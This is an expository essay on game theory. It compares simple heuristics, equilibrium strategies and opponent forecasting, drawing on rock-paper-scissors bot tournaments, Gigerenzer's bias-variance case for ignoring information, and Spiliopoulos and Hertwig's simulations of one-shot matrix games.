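# Heuristics versus equilibrium reasoning: when simple adaptive rules outperform rational forecasting in games

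## Three ways to play a game, and what an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. Bidding at an auction, setting a price against a competitor and playing a hand of poker are all games in this sense. Game theorists usually recommend an equilibrium strategy, which is roughly a strategy that nobody would regret once they saw what everyone else was doing. A player can instead follow a simple rule, such as repeating whatever worked last time, or try to predict what the others will do and choose the best reply. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and researchers in his tradition argue that simple rules often do best when the world is uncertain. This is much less obvious when the uncertainty comes from an opponent who may be thinking too.

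### Best responses and equilibria

The game below comes from *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2020). The row player chooses Up, Middle or Down, and the column player chooses Left, Centre or Right, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff (hers) and the column player's (his).

| | Left | Centre | Right |
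|---|---|---|---|
| Up | hers 58, his 57 | hers 32, his 89 | hers 94, his 41 |
| Middle | hers 34, his 46 | hers 23, his 31 | hers 37, his 16 |
| Down | hers 70, his 74 | hers 41, his 12 | hers 23, his 53 |

A best response is the choice that earns the most given a belief about what the others will do. If the row player is sure that her opponent will play Left, her best response is Down, which pays 70 against 58 for Up and 34 for Middle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here it is Down and Left. Down is her best response to Left, and Left pays him 74 against Down, while his other actions pay only 12 and 53. This is the game's only equilibrium, and eliminating inferior actions is enough to find it. Up pays her more than Middle whatever he does, so she has no reason to play Middle. With Middle gone, Left always pays him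 more than Right. With Right gone, Down always pays her more than Up, and his best response to Down is Left.

Many games have no equilibrium in which both players settle on a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, it is sensible to be unpredictable even to oneself. A player can do this with a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability and leaves the choice to chance. If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which each player picks rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each.

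### The rule follower, the equilibrium player and the forecaster

A rule follower uses a heuristic, a decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. One heuristic is to go for the largest payoff in the table, which in the game above leads the row player to choose Up to try for the 94. An adaptive rule is a heuristic for repeated play that changes its choice in response to past results without modelling the opponent. For example, win-stay, lose-shift repeats the last action if it succeeded and changes it if it failed.

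An equilibrium player works out an equilibrium from the payoffs and plays one part in it. Nothing the opponent has done enters the calculation.

A forecaster estimates what the others will do and plays a best response to the estimate. Without past play, the estimate has to come from reasoning, and level-k reasoning is the standard model of how people might do this. Level 0 plays at random, level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on. In the game above, a level-1 row player averages her payoffs along each row, gets about 61 for Up, 31 for Middle and 45 for Down, and plays Up. A level-1 column player does the same with his columns and plays Left. At level 2, she expects Left and plays Down, while he expects Up and plays Centre, hoping for 89. He gets 89 if she is at level 1, but if she is also at level 2 he gets 12, when Left would have given him 74. In this game, his extra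 step of reasoning helps only against an opponent at exactly level 1.

Level 1 falls between a rule and a forecast. It is formally a best response to a belief, but the belief is crude, and a player who uses it doesn't need to look at the opponent's payoffs. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig class it as a heuristic, along with levels 2 and 3, although those two use the opponent's payoffs and are forecasts in the ordinary sense.

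Fictitious play is the simplest way to forecast an opponent's actions from past play. The player counts how often the opponent has used each action, assumes the opponent chooses independently each round with those fixed probabilities, and best-responds to them. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, scissors has an expected payoff of 0.35 per round (0.60 from beating paper minus 0.25 from losing to rock), compared with 0.10 for paper and −0.45 for rock, so fictitious play chooses scissors.

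The weakness of fictitious play is that it assumes fixed probabilities. Another example from the same work is an opponent who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. Each move's share stays close to 1/3, so the counts give almost no sign that the next move is certain. After each rock, rock is one ahead in the counts, so fictitious play chooses paper and ties with the opponent's paper. Rock and paper are then level, with scissors one behind, so it chooses paper again and loses to scissors. The counts are now equal, so all three moves look equally good, and the next round comes out even on average. Fictitious play therefore loses an average of one point every three rounds.

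A forecaster that counts how each move relates to the previous one does far better against the same pattern. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a program that records whether a player repeats the last move, switches to the move that beats it, or switches to the move it beats. The program predicts that the player will do the most common of these and plays whatever beats the predicted move. It would win nearly every round against the rock-paper-scissors cycle, which always switches to the move that beats the last one. Each time a player uses any of these habits, its count rises, so the player's chance of winning with it can only stay the same or fall.

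### What equilibrium play secures in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat. This is the minimax guarantee. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, call such a strategy unbeatable. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that both players use equilibrium strategies, and that one player earns v on average and her opponent earns −v. Because this is an equilibrium, no other strategy would earn him more than −v against hers. Since his gain is her loss, nothing he does can push her average below v, which is 0 in a fair game.

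A player who settles for the guarantee can miss gains that a predictable opponent makes available. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point at stake each round, the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This is a systematic deviation, meaning a stable and predictable departure from equilibrium play. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 points a round on average. Rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. The equilibrium player chooses each of the three equally often and so earns their average, which is 0. A forecaster who has noticed the bias plays paper every time and can expect to earn 25 points in 100 rounds.

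But a player who always chooses paper is easy to exploit. If the opponent switches to scissors, the forecaster loses 1 point a round, which cancels the average gain from four earlier rounds. The forecaster comes out ahead only if the scissors phase makes up less than a fifth of the match, so the result depends heavily on how quickly the forecaster notices the switch. After 100 rounds of the old pattern, fictitious play keeps choosing paper for 13 more rounds before switching to rock. A cruder version, which plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far, takes 25 rounds, and by then it has lost all 25 points it had gained.

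One compromise is to start with an equilibrium strategy and shift towards exploiting the opponent as evidence of a weakness builds up. Brown and Sandholm point out that, except in certain restricted ways, any such shift makes the player exploitable, because the opponent can also change strategy at any moment. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* proposes trying to exploit only opponents whose play is far enough from equilibrium. This reduces false alarms but doesn't protect against an opponent who deliberately plays badly for a while and then switches.

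Programmers have argued over this trade-off since 1999, when Darse Billings announced a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors against each other. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), he barred the random equilibrium player and told entrants that they should not want to enter it, because it was bound to finish near the middle of the rankings. He separated "optimal" play, which draws every match, from "maximal" play, which takes a risk to profit from the opponent's faults.

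Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, later put 43 programs from those early contests through a full round of 1,000-round matches. Twenty-five were competition entries and 18 were simpler programs that filled out the field. A selection of the results:

| Program | How it plays | Average points per match | Heaviest average loss to any program in the field |
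|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | many predictors, with elaborate matching of past play | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | several predictors, plus second-guessing | 255 | 5 |
| Randbot | equilibrium: 1/3 each | 0.2 | 1 |
| Freqbot2 | beats the opponent's most frequent move | −342 | 999 |
| Copybot | beats the opponent's last move | −475 | 997 |
| Rockbot | always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Billings was right about the random player, which came 27th of the 43 on average points. The best forecasters earned more than a quarter of a point a round. Yet Freqbot2, a forecaster closely related to fictitious play, finished far below random play, and at least one program beat it in practically every round. Its next move follows from the opponent's past moves, so anyone who guesses the rule can compute the move in advance. The simple fixed rules did even worse, for the same reason.

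Iocaine Powder, which won the first contest, protects itself by running several predictors at once and building six strategies from each. The predictors include frequency counts, searches for earlier stretches of play that resemble the current one, and random guessing. For each predictor, one strategy beats the predicted move, another beats the reply of an opponent who has foreseen that, and so on. The program then plays whichever strategy has the best record so far in the match.

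A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. That opponent may not be among the 43 programs, so Greenberg's heaviest loss against them, under 4 points in 1,000 rounds, does not show that a good enough forecaster escapes the trade-off altogether. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the heaviest loss per program averaged 420 points, compared with 316 against the field.

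The gains depend just as much on the opponents. Lanctot and colleagues also had Chinchilla, a language model with no special training for the game, predict each opponent's next move and play the move that beats it. It averaged 201 points a match. Two-thirds of its total came from six opponents, including Rockbot, Copybot and Freqbot2, and without those six its average would have been 79. It lost narrowly to Greenberg and Iocaine Powder. Researchers still use these programs as test opponents, for instance in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), partly because they include both weak and strong players. Because of that mixture, only the random player's score would carry over to a different set of opponents.

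Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because an equilibrium player never profits from an opponent's mistakes, since every action does equally well against the even mixture. If the game had a fourth action that lost to the other three, the equilibrium player would never use it and would win every time the opponent used it. Brown and Sandholm stress that equilibrium play wins on average in complicated games, where people often choose bad actions.

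### Games in which the guarantee fails

The proof of the minimax guarantee requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed, so a deviation that hurts the player who makes it must help the other. In most dealings between people, a deviation can hurt both. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the standard example from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

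It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since a hunter who deviates gets 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare. Suppose one hunter hunts stag but her partner hunts hare. His payoff falls from 4 to 3 and hers falls from 4 to 0, so playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee her the equilibrium payoff. If she thinks he will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and should hunt hare, which is why theorists call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. Hunting hare does guarantee 3, but only because a hare hunter's payoff does not depend on the partner.

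Forecasting from past play does not lead the hunters to switch from hare to stag. Two players who use fictitious play will hunt hare forever if they both start by hunting hare, because each sees a partner who has never hunted stag. Skyrms reports that large populations also spend almost all their time hunting hare when their members drift towards whichever choice has had the highest payoff, with a small chance of error. In experiments, people sometimes hunt stag despite the risk, which Skyrms takes as a sign that the theory is missing something.

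The stag hunt also shows that the advice "play an equilibrium strategy" is incomplete when a game has several equilibria. Mailath (1998) observes that the many equilibria of a game often have dramatically different properties, so game theory must address which one to expect. Players can fail to coordinate even when the equilibria are equally good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplest coordination game, two players get 1 each if they match in either of two ways and nothing otherwise, so the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one way to the other.

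With more than two players, equilibrium strategies chosen separately may not form an equilibrium together, even in a zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one independently and takes a spot from it, the chosen spots will almost certainly not be evenly spaced. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games.

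Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed what knowledge is enough for players' beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. They read a mixed strategy as the other player's uncertainty, so nobody needs to toss a coin. For example, "rock with probability 1/3" describes what the opponent expects. In a two-player game, the players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational (that is, best-responds to their own beliefs), and knows what the other believes they will do. If player A thinks player B might play some action, and A knows B's payoffs, beliefs and rationality, that action must be a best response to what B believes. The same holds for B's beliefs about A.

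When there are three or more players, they must also share a common prior, meaning that any differences between their probabilities come only from differences in information. Their beliefs about one another must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But they show by examples that the result can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped.

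The requirement about players' beliefs is the hardest to justify. Two people can know the same payoffs and believe each other to be rational, yet have no idea what the other expects them to do. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of this literature, concludes that belief-based justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig add that equilibrium theory doesn't specify how players would arrive at the right beliefs, and that finding an equilibrium can take a great deal of computation.

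Strategic uncertainty means not knowing which strategy or rule the other players use. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can ignore it by playing the equilibrium strategy, but will then only break even on average. In a stag hunt, a player has to estimate the probability that the other player will hunt stag. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if that probability is above 3/4.

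## Gigerenzer's case for ignoring information, and whether it holds against opponents

Gigerenzer's best-known argument is that using all the available information can make an estimate worse, even when the information is free and there is plenty of time to process it. If this holds in games, a hunter estimating whether her partner will go for stag might do better to ignore some of what she knows about him. But Gigerenzer and his colleagues worked the argument out for things that do not respond to predictions, such as the populations of cities and the spread of flu, so whether it carries over to opponents is a separate question.

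### Why ignoring data can improve a prediction

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that some mental shortcuts improve accuracy as well as saving effort, whereas the usual defence of shortcuts is that they save effort at some cost in accuracy. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses yes-or-no cues, for instance whether a city has a football team in the top league, and checks them in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer in the past. As soon as a cue favours one city, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining cues.

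Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report a comparison of take-the-best with tallying, multiple regression and minimalist on 20 sets of real data. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally. Multiple regression estimates the best weight for each cue from the data. Minimalist works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest.

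| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data it was fitted to, but on new data it fell behind both take-the-best and tallying. The differences were only a few points, but regression used three times as many cues as take-the-best. Minimalist came last, so ignoring information does not by itself improve accuracy. Take-the-best beat minimalist by six points because it used past data to order the cues.

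Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula from statistics, which splits a model's prediction error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a researcher draws many samples from the same source and fits the same kind of model to each. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance is how widely the fitted models scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness that no model can predict. A flexible model has low bias because it can take almost any shape, but it has high variance because that shape depends heavily on the sample. A rigid model may be wrong in the same way every time, but it hardly changes from sample to sample.

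They illustrate this by fitting polynomials, curves that can bend more often the higher their degree, to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Raising the degree always improved the fit to the 30 days, but a degree-4 curve was best at predicting other days. They then invented a town whose true temperature curve had degree 3, so that they could measure bias and variance separately. With enough data, a degree-10 curve can match the true curve, which a degree-2 curve can never do. But with 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve predicted better, because the degree-10 curve had bent to fit the noise.

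The main thing take-the-best ignores is how the cues depend on one another. A more thorough version of the rule recalculates each cue's value to account for the cues before it. On the city data, this lowered accuracy to about the level of neural networks and other flexible methods. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, where the thorough version was more accurate. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it was less accurate because its variance was higher. They describe the rule as a bet that ignoring dependencies will keep variance low, and in this environment the bet failed.

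The choice of test also affects which method wins. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city data. Take-the-best matched or beat them when trained on up to 40% of the cities, and did worse with larger samples. Brighton later pointed out that their test had included the training cities, which favours methods that overfit, meaning they fit the accidents of a sample. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

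Gigerenzer's group uses the term ecological rationality for the view that a rule is good or bad only relative to its environment. Simple rules have the best chance when observations are few and noisy, because variance is then the larger part of the error. It also helps if the rule's bias is small. Suppose four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first cue that separates two options then outweighs all the later ones together, so using that cue alone gives the same answer as adding up all four. According to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, this condition and two related ones are very common in practice. They cite Özgür Şimşek's study of 51 real data sets, where a one-cue rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases in the median data set.

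Simple rules can do worse when cues conflict. In a commentary printed with Todd and Gigerenzer's article, James Shanteau and Rickey Thomas simulated choices among three options with two cues. When the cues tended to agree, choosing by the more important cue alone gave the same answer as an ideal weighting 90% of the time. This fell to 76% when a good score on one cue usually meant a poor score on the other, as with price and quality. Equal weighting fell from 93% to 70%, and weighting the cues by rank fell only from 96% to 84%. None of these rules had to estimate weights from a small sample, so the simulation measured the error from bias but not the benefit of lower variance.

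### Stable and uncertain worlds

Gigerenzer's more general lesson, which he calls the stable-world principle, is that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with large amounts of data (*One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Behavioral Scientist, 2022, an extract from one of his books). In an uncertain world the future may not resemble the past, so a large record of the past can mislead.

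Gigerenzer's example is Google Flu Trends, a program that used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. Google's engineers chose 45 search terms out of about 50 million. The program had been fitted to winter flu seasons, and it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began in spring. The engineers responded by raising the number of terms to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google shut the program down in 2015.

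*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that repeats the latest official figure, which is a week old. Over more than eight years, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A forecast of no flu visits at all would have been off by about 1.8 points.

This is weaker evidence for ignoring information than it looks. The simple rule used the official count, while Google's program used searches, so the two differed in the kind of data as well as the amount. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also found that a regression with two adjustable parameters, using the same official figure, was just as accurate as the simple rule. The regression was slightly better on the figures as first published, before later corrections, with an error of 0.24 against 0.27. A rule that repeated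 the figure from a year earlier was just as simple but had an error of 0.73, so having a recent and relevant number helped most.

A financial example comes closer to games. The 1/N rule divides an investor's money equally among the N available funds. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test of this rule against 14 methods that calculate an optimal portfolio from ten years of past returns. Across seven investment problems, 1/N ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and none of the other 14 consistently earned more. A level-1 player reasons in a very similar way, giving equal weight to each of her opponent's actions.

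### Sterelny's objection

Fund prices may be hard to predict, but nobody sets them to deceive a particular investor. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks this difference is crucial. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, quote his objection to simple rules: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Sterelny's central idea in *Thought in a hostile world* (2003) is that thought evolved as a response to threats. Enemies and competitors do direct harm, and they also make the world harder to understand by lying, hiding and pretending to be something else.

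In one of Gigerenzer's favourite examples, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land. She watches the ball and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. Sterelny thinks the environments where such rules succeed rarely contain competitors who respond to what the rule's user does. He asks for tests on harder problems, such as judging whether someone is lying or will be a reliable partner.

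Colin Allen had already made a similar objection in *The evolution of rational demons* (2000). Simple rules depend on reliable structure in the environment, and in a passive environment one person's choices change that structure very little. But a competitor may be able to find a rule's weaknesses and set up situations that exploit them.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues do give examples of rules that work against living opponents. Bats and dragonflies keep a constant angle to their prey, much as the fielder does with the ball. The rule still works when the prey changes direction because it depends only on where the prey is now. Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe how a red deer stag decides whether to challenge a rival. He first compares their roars. If that does not settle it, the two walk side by side, and they fight only if the walk is also inconclusive. The rival has a reason to mislead,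 so the rule's reliability depends on how hard it is to fake a roar.

In their reply to Allen, Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules for detecting cheats can regulate social exchange without logical reasoning. They add that a strictly logical player can be predictable and therefore easy to exploit, so erratic behaviour is better in many situations. This is a fair objection to logic, but it applies equally to fixed rules. Copybot and Freqbot2 both followed such rules at rock-paper-scissors and lost heavily. The safe way to be erratic in that game is to play the equilibrium strategy.

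Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, go further and propose that social intelligence is not a different kind of intelligence, and that the same sort of simple rules can serve in social and non-social problems. Hertwig and colleagues give a possible reason. People differ in what they want and how they decide, and they do not always act consistently, so a player who meets an opponent only once or a few times has almost no chance of working out what kind of opponent he is facing. If simple rules do best when uncertainty is high and data are scarce, they should do well here. In support, they cite Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's simulation of one-shot matrix games, in which level 1 outperformed the Nash equilibrium strategy.

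This answers only part of Sterelny's objection. A competitor in a one-shot game never sees the rule in action and so cannot adapt to it, but in repeated play he can. A virus does not change course because a forecaster has made a mistake, whereas an opponent who has worked out a player's rule can choose the action that makes her mistakes hurt her most. The level-2 column player in the matrix game does this when he answers Up with Centre, which leaves the level-1 row player with about half of what she expected.

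### How many observations a forecast needs

The argument about bias and variance applies almost unchanged to games against an opponent who does not adapt. Gigerenzer and Brighton do not work out such a case, but a simple example shows when counting an opponent's past moves gives better estimates than assuming all his moves are equally likely.

Suppose an opponent chooses among K actions in every round with fixed probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. A player wants to estimate the average payoff of one of her own actions. The exact average is the sum of her payoffs against each of his actions, each multiplied by that action's probability. She doesn't know the probabilities, so she replaces them with weights that add up to 1. If her payoffs are independent of one another and equally variable, the mean squared error of her estimate is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between her weights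 and the true probabilities.

Let Q stand for p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². This is the chance that the opponent makes the same choice in two given rounds, so it measures how concentrated his play is. It ranges from 1/K, when he plays all his actions equally often, to 1, when he always plays the same one.

If she uses the frequencies from s observed rounds as her weights, the frequency of an action with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/s. Adding these up over all his actions gives

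error from counting = (1 − Q)/s

All of this is variance, since the frequencies are right on average. If she instead gives every action the weight 1/K, she makes the same error whatever she has observed. The squared differences between 1/K and the true probabilities add up to

error from equal weights = Q − 1/K

All of this is bias. The two errors are equal when

s = (1 − Q)/(Q − 1/K)

With fewer observations equal weights are more accurate, and with more observations counting is. Some examples:

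| Opponent's probabilities | Q | Observations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions: one 28%, the others 8% each | 0.136 | 24 |
| Ten actions: one 55%, the others 5% each | 0.325 | 3 |
| Three actions: one 50%, the others 25% each | 0.375 | 15 |
| Any number of actions, all equally likely | 1/K | never |

The first two opponents each have a favourite action. Counting an opponent's actions becomes worthwhile after 3 observations if the preference is the stronger one and after 24 if it is the weaker one, because a weak preference is harder to tell from chance and ignoring it does the player less harm.

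The player needs many more observations when the opponent's behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose the first opponent faces 100 situations equally often, and his favourite action in one is no help in predicting his favourite in another. She now needs 24 observations of each situation, or 2,400 in all. She could pool the situations, but if his favourites vary enough, the pooled counts will be nearly even and little more useful than equal weights. A detailed model of an opponent in a large game such as poker overfits when it has too few observations of each situation.

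Having many situations matters less if the opponent is very regular. The player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors has a different habit after each of the three moves, but always follows it. Q is then 1 in every situation and the break-even number is 0, so one observation of each habit is enough.

These figures measure the accuracy of estimates, but a player can choose well from a poor estimate. The third case in the table is the rock-paper-scissors opponent who favours rock. The formula is exact for this game when the squared error is averaged over the player's three actions, so counting needs 15 rounds to become more accurate than equal weights. But equal weights predict an average payoff of 0 for rock, paper and scissors alike, so they give the player no reason to prefer any of them. If she just beats the opponent's last move, which is a forecast from one observation, she already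 earns an average of 1/16 of a point a round. On average she gains 1/4 of a point after each rock, loses 1/4 after each paper and breaks even after each scissors, and rock comes up twice as often as paper.

Equal weights are more useful when a player's own actions have different average payoffs, as Up, Middle and Down do in the matrix game, but they can still lead her to choose badly. If the column player chooses Left 80% of the time and Centre and Right 10% each, Down earns the row player 62.4 on average and Up only 59. A level-1 player keeps choosing Up however long the game lasts.

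The formula also leaves out the opponent's payoffs, a kind of information that a temperature record lacks. If one of the opponent's actions gives him a lower payoff than another whatever the player does, she can give that action a low weight without having watched him play.

### Combining counts with equal weights

A player can mix counting and equal weights, for example by using Bayesian statistics. She starts with a prior, the beliefs she holds before seeing the data, and adjusts it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data move it.

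Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, prove that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of Bayesian inference. They built two Bayesian learning models whose answers converge on those of the heuristics as the priors become more extreme. On this view, someone who ignores data acts as if her prior were so strong that no evidence could change it, and a weaker prior would let her learn something. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, apply this idea by building the heuristics into regression models as priors. The heuristic guides the predictions when data are scarce, and the data can override it when they are plentiful.

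Gigerenzer and Brighton accept part of this. They cite ridge regression, which pulls its estimated weights towards zero, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. They say it often beats unbiased methods because it reduces the error from variance by more than it increases the error from bias.

In the game with K actions, the player can shrink the observed frequencies towards equal weights. After s observations, her estimate is most accurate if she gives equal weights a share of b/(s + b) and the observed frequencies the rest, where b is the break-even number of observations. Against the opponent who plays his favourite action 28% of the time, b is 24, so this is equivalent to starting with 24 imaginary observations spread evenly over his ten actions. After 24 real rounds, she gives the two methods equal shares, and her mean squared error is half of what either would give alone. With the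 right share, the mixture beats both methods at every sample size, unless the opponent plays every action with equal probability or always plays the same one.

In rock-paper-scissors, shrinkage leaves her choice the same as if she had only counted, because it scales her three estimates towards 0 by the same proportion and so keeps their order. It makes a difference in games where some of her actions are better than others on average.

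But the right share depends on b, and b depends on the probabilities she is trying to learn. Suppose she has mostly met opponents with weak preferences, sets b at 24, and then meets the opponent who plays one action 55% of the time. After 24 rounds, the mean squared error of her mixture is more than twice that of plain counting. She can revise b as she learns more about him, but that also takes observations. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue more generally that nobody can keep both bias and variance low without guessing which patterns will occur. A prior is such a guess, and it helps only if it roughly matches the opponents she meets.

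The calculation also assumes that the opponent's probabilities stay the same. Suppose the player has watched the 55% opponent long enough to learn his probabilities exactly, and he then switches to a different favourite. In the units of the formulas above, her forecast error jumps to 0.5, while the error from equal weights stays at 0.225. Giving any weight to the old frequencies now makes her estimate worse than using equal weights alone. If she had watched 100 rounds before the switch and keeps counting every round, she needs about 50 more before her counts again predict better than equal weights. An opponent who knows she is counting can switch on purpose.

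She can recover faster by forgetting old rounds. Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, find that finite memory evolves in changing environments, and not only because remembering takes resources. But a short memory also limits how much data she can use. If she counts only the last 20 rounds, the old pattern will be gone from her counts 20 rounds after a switch. Against the opponent with the 28% favourite, however, counts need 24 rounds to become as accurate as equal weights, so hers alone never will. A well-chosen mixture of counts and equal weights would still be more accurate than either.

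## One-shot matrix games between strangers

If Gigerenzer's argument applies to games, simple rules should do well when strangers play only once. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested this by generating random matrix games and having ten decision policies play one another. Two simple rules outperformed equilibrium play. Their advantage over forecasting is much less robust because it depends on how common each kind of opponent is.

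### The ten policies

The earlier matrix game shows how the policies differ. The row player chooses Up, Middle or Down, and the column player chooses Left, Centre or Right.

| Policy | How the player chooses | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any action, with equal probability | any | any |
| Maxmax | the action with the player's highest possible payoff | Up (94) | Centre (89) |
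| Maxmin | the action with the best worst-case payoff | Up (at least 32) | Left (at least 46) |
| Level-1 | the action with the highest average payoff | Up (61) | Left (59) |
| Dominance-1 | the same, after crossing out the opponent's dominated actions | Down (55.5) | Left (65.5) |
| Level-2 | best response to a level-1 opponent | Down (70 against Left) | Centre (89 against Up) |
| Level-3 | best response to a level-2 opponent | Down (41 against Centre) | Left (74 against Down) |
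| Social maximum | aims for the cell with the largest total payoff | Down (70 + 74) | Left |
| Equality | aims for the cell with the most equal payoffs | Up (58 and 57) | Left |
| Equilibrium | plays a part in a Nash equilibrium | Down | Left |

A dominated action gives a lower payoff than some other action, whatever the opponent does. Left dominates Right, so a dominance-1 row player ignores the Right column. Without the 94 in that column, Up averages only 45 and Down is better.

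Seven of the ten column players choose Left, two choose Centre, and one chooses at random. If the row player is equally likely to meet any of them, Down earns her 61.7 on average and Up 53.1. A level-1 player therefore does worse in this game than an equilibrium player. She gives the 94 a weight of one third, but only the random opponent ever plays Right, and only a third of the time. A rule that does worse here could still do better over a large number of games, which is what the simulation measured.

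### How the policies performed over many games

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions each player had (2 to 20), the share of payoffs missing from the table a player saw (0 to 80%), and the correlation between the two players' payoffs (−0.5, 0 or 0.5). The players' interests tended to conflict at −0.5, were unrelated at 0, and tended to agree at 0.5. For each of the 969 combinations, the researchers drew 25,000 games and had every policy play every policy, including itself.

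The payoffs came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A player filled in any missing payoffs with invented values that matched the mean, spread and correlation of the payoffs she could see. She then applied her policy to the completed table but earned the true payoffs.

The researchers used three criteria:

- The average score is a policy's mean payoff when every kind of opponent is equally likely. Level-1 and dominance-1 share the weight of a single opponent, because in large games they nearly always choose the same action.
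- The worst-case score is the policy's mean payoff against whichever of the ten opponents is worst for it.
- The robustness score allows for every possible mix of opponents. For each mix, the policy gets a rank between 0 (the lowest earner) and 100 (the highest), and the score is the average of these ranks.

| Policy | Average score: interests conflict | Unrelated | Agree | All games | Worst case, all games | Robustness, all games |
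|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 81 |
| Level-1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 7.9 | 76 |
| Level-2 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 24.7 | −7.8 | 65 |
| Level-3 | 12.1 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 23.6 | 6.6 | 61 |
| Social maximum | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | 22.8 | 2.7 | 59 |
| Equilibrium | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 54 |
| Maxmin | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 45 |
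| Maxmax | 5.4 | 14.2 | 32.2 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| Equality | −3.6 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.7 | −4.6 | 12 |
| Random | −4.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 1.3 | −5.4 | 6 |

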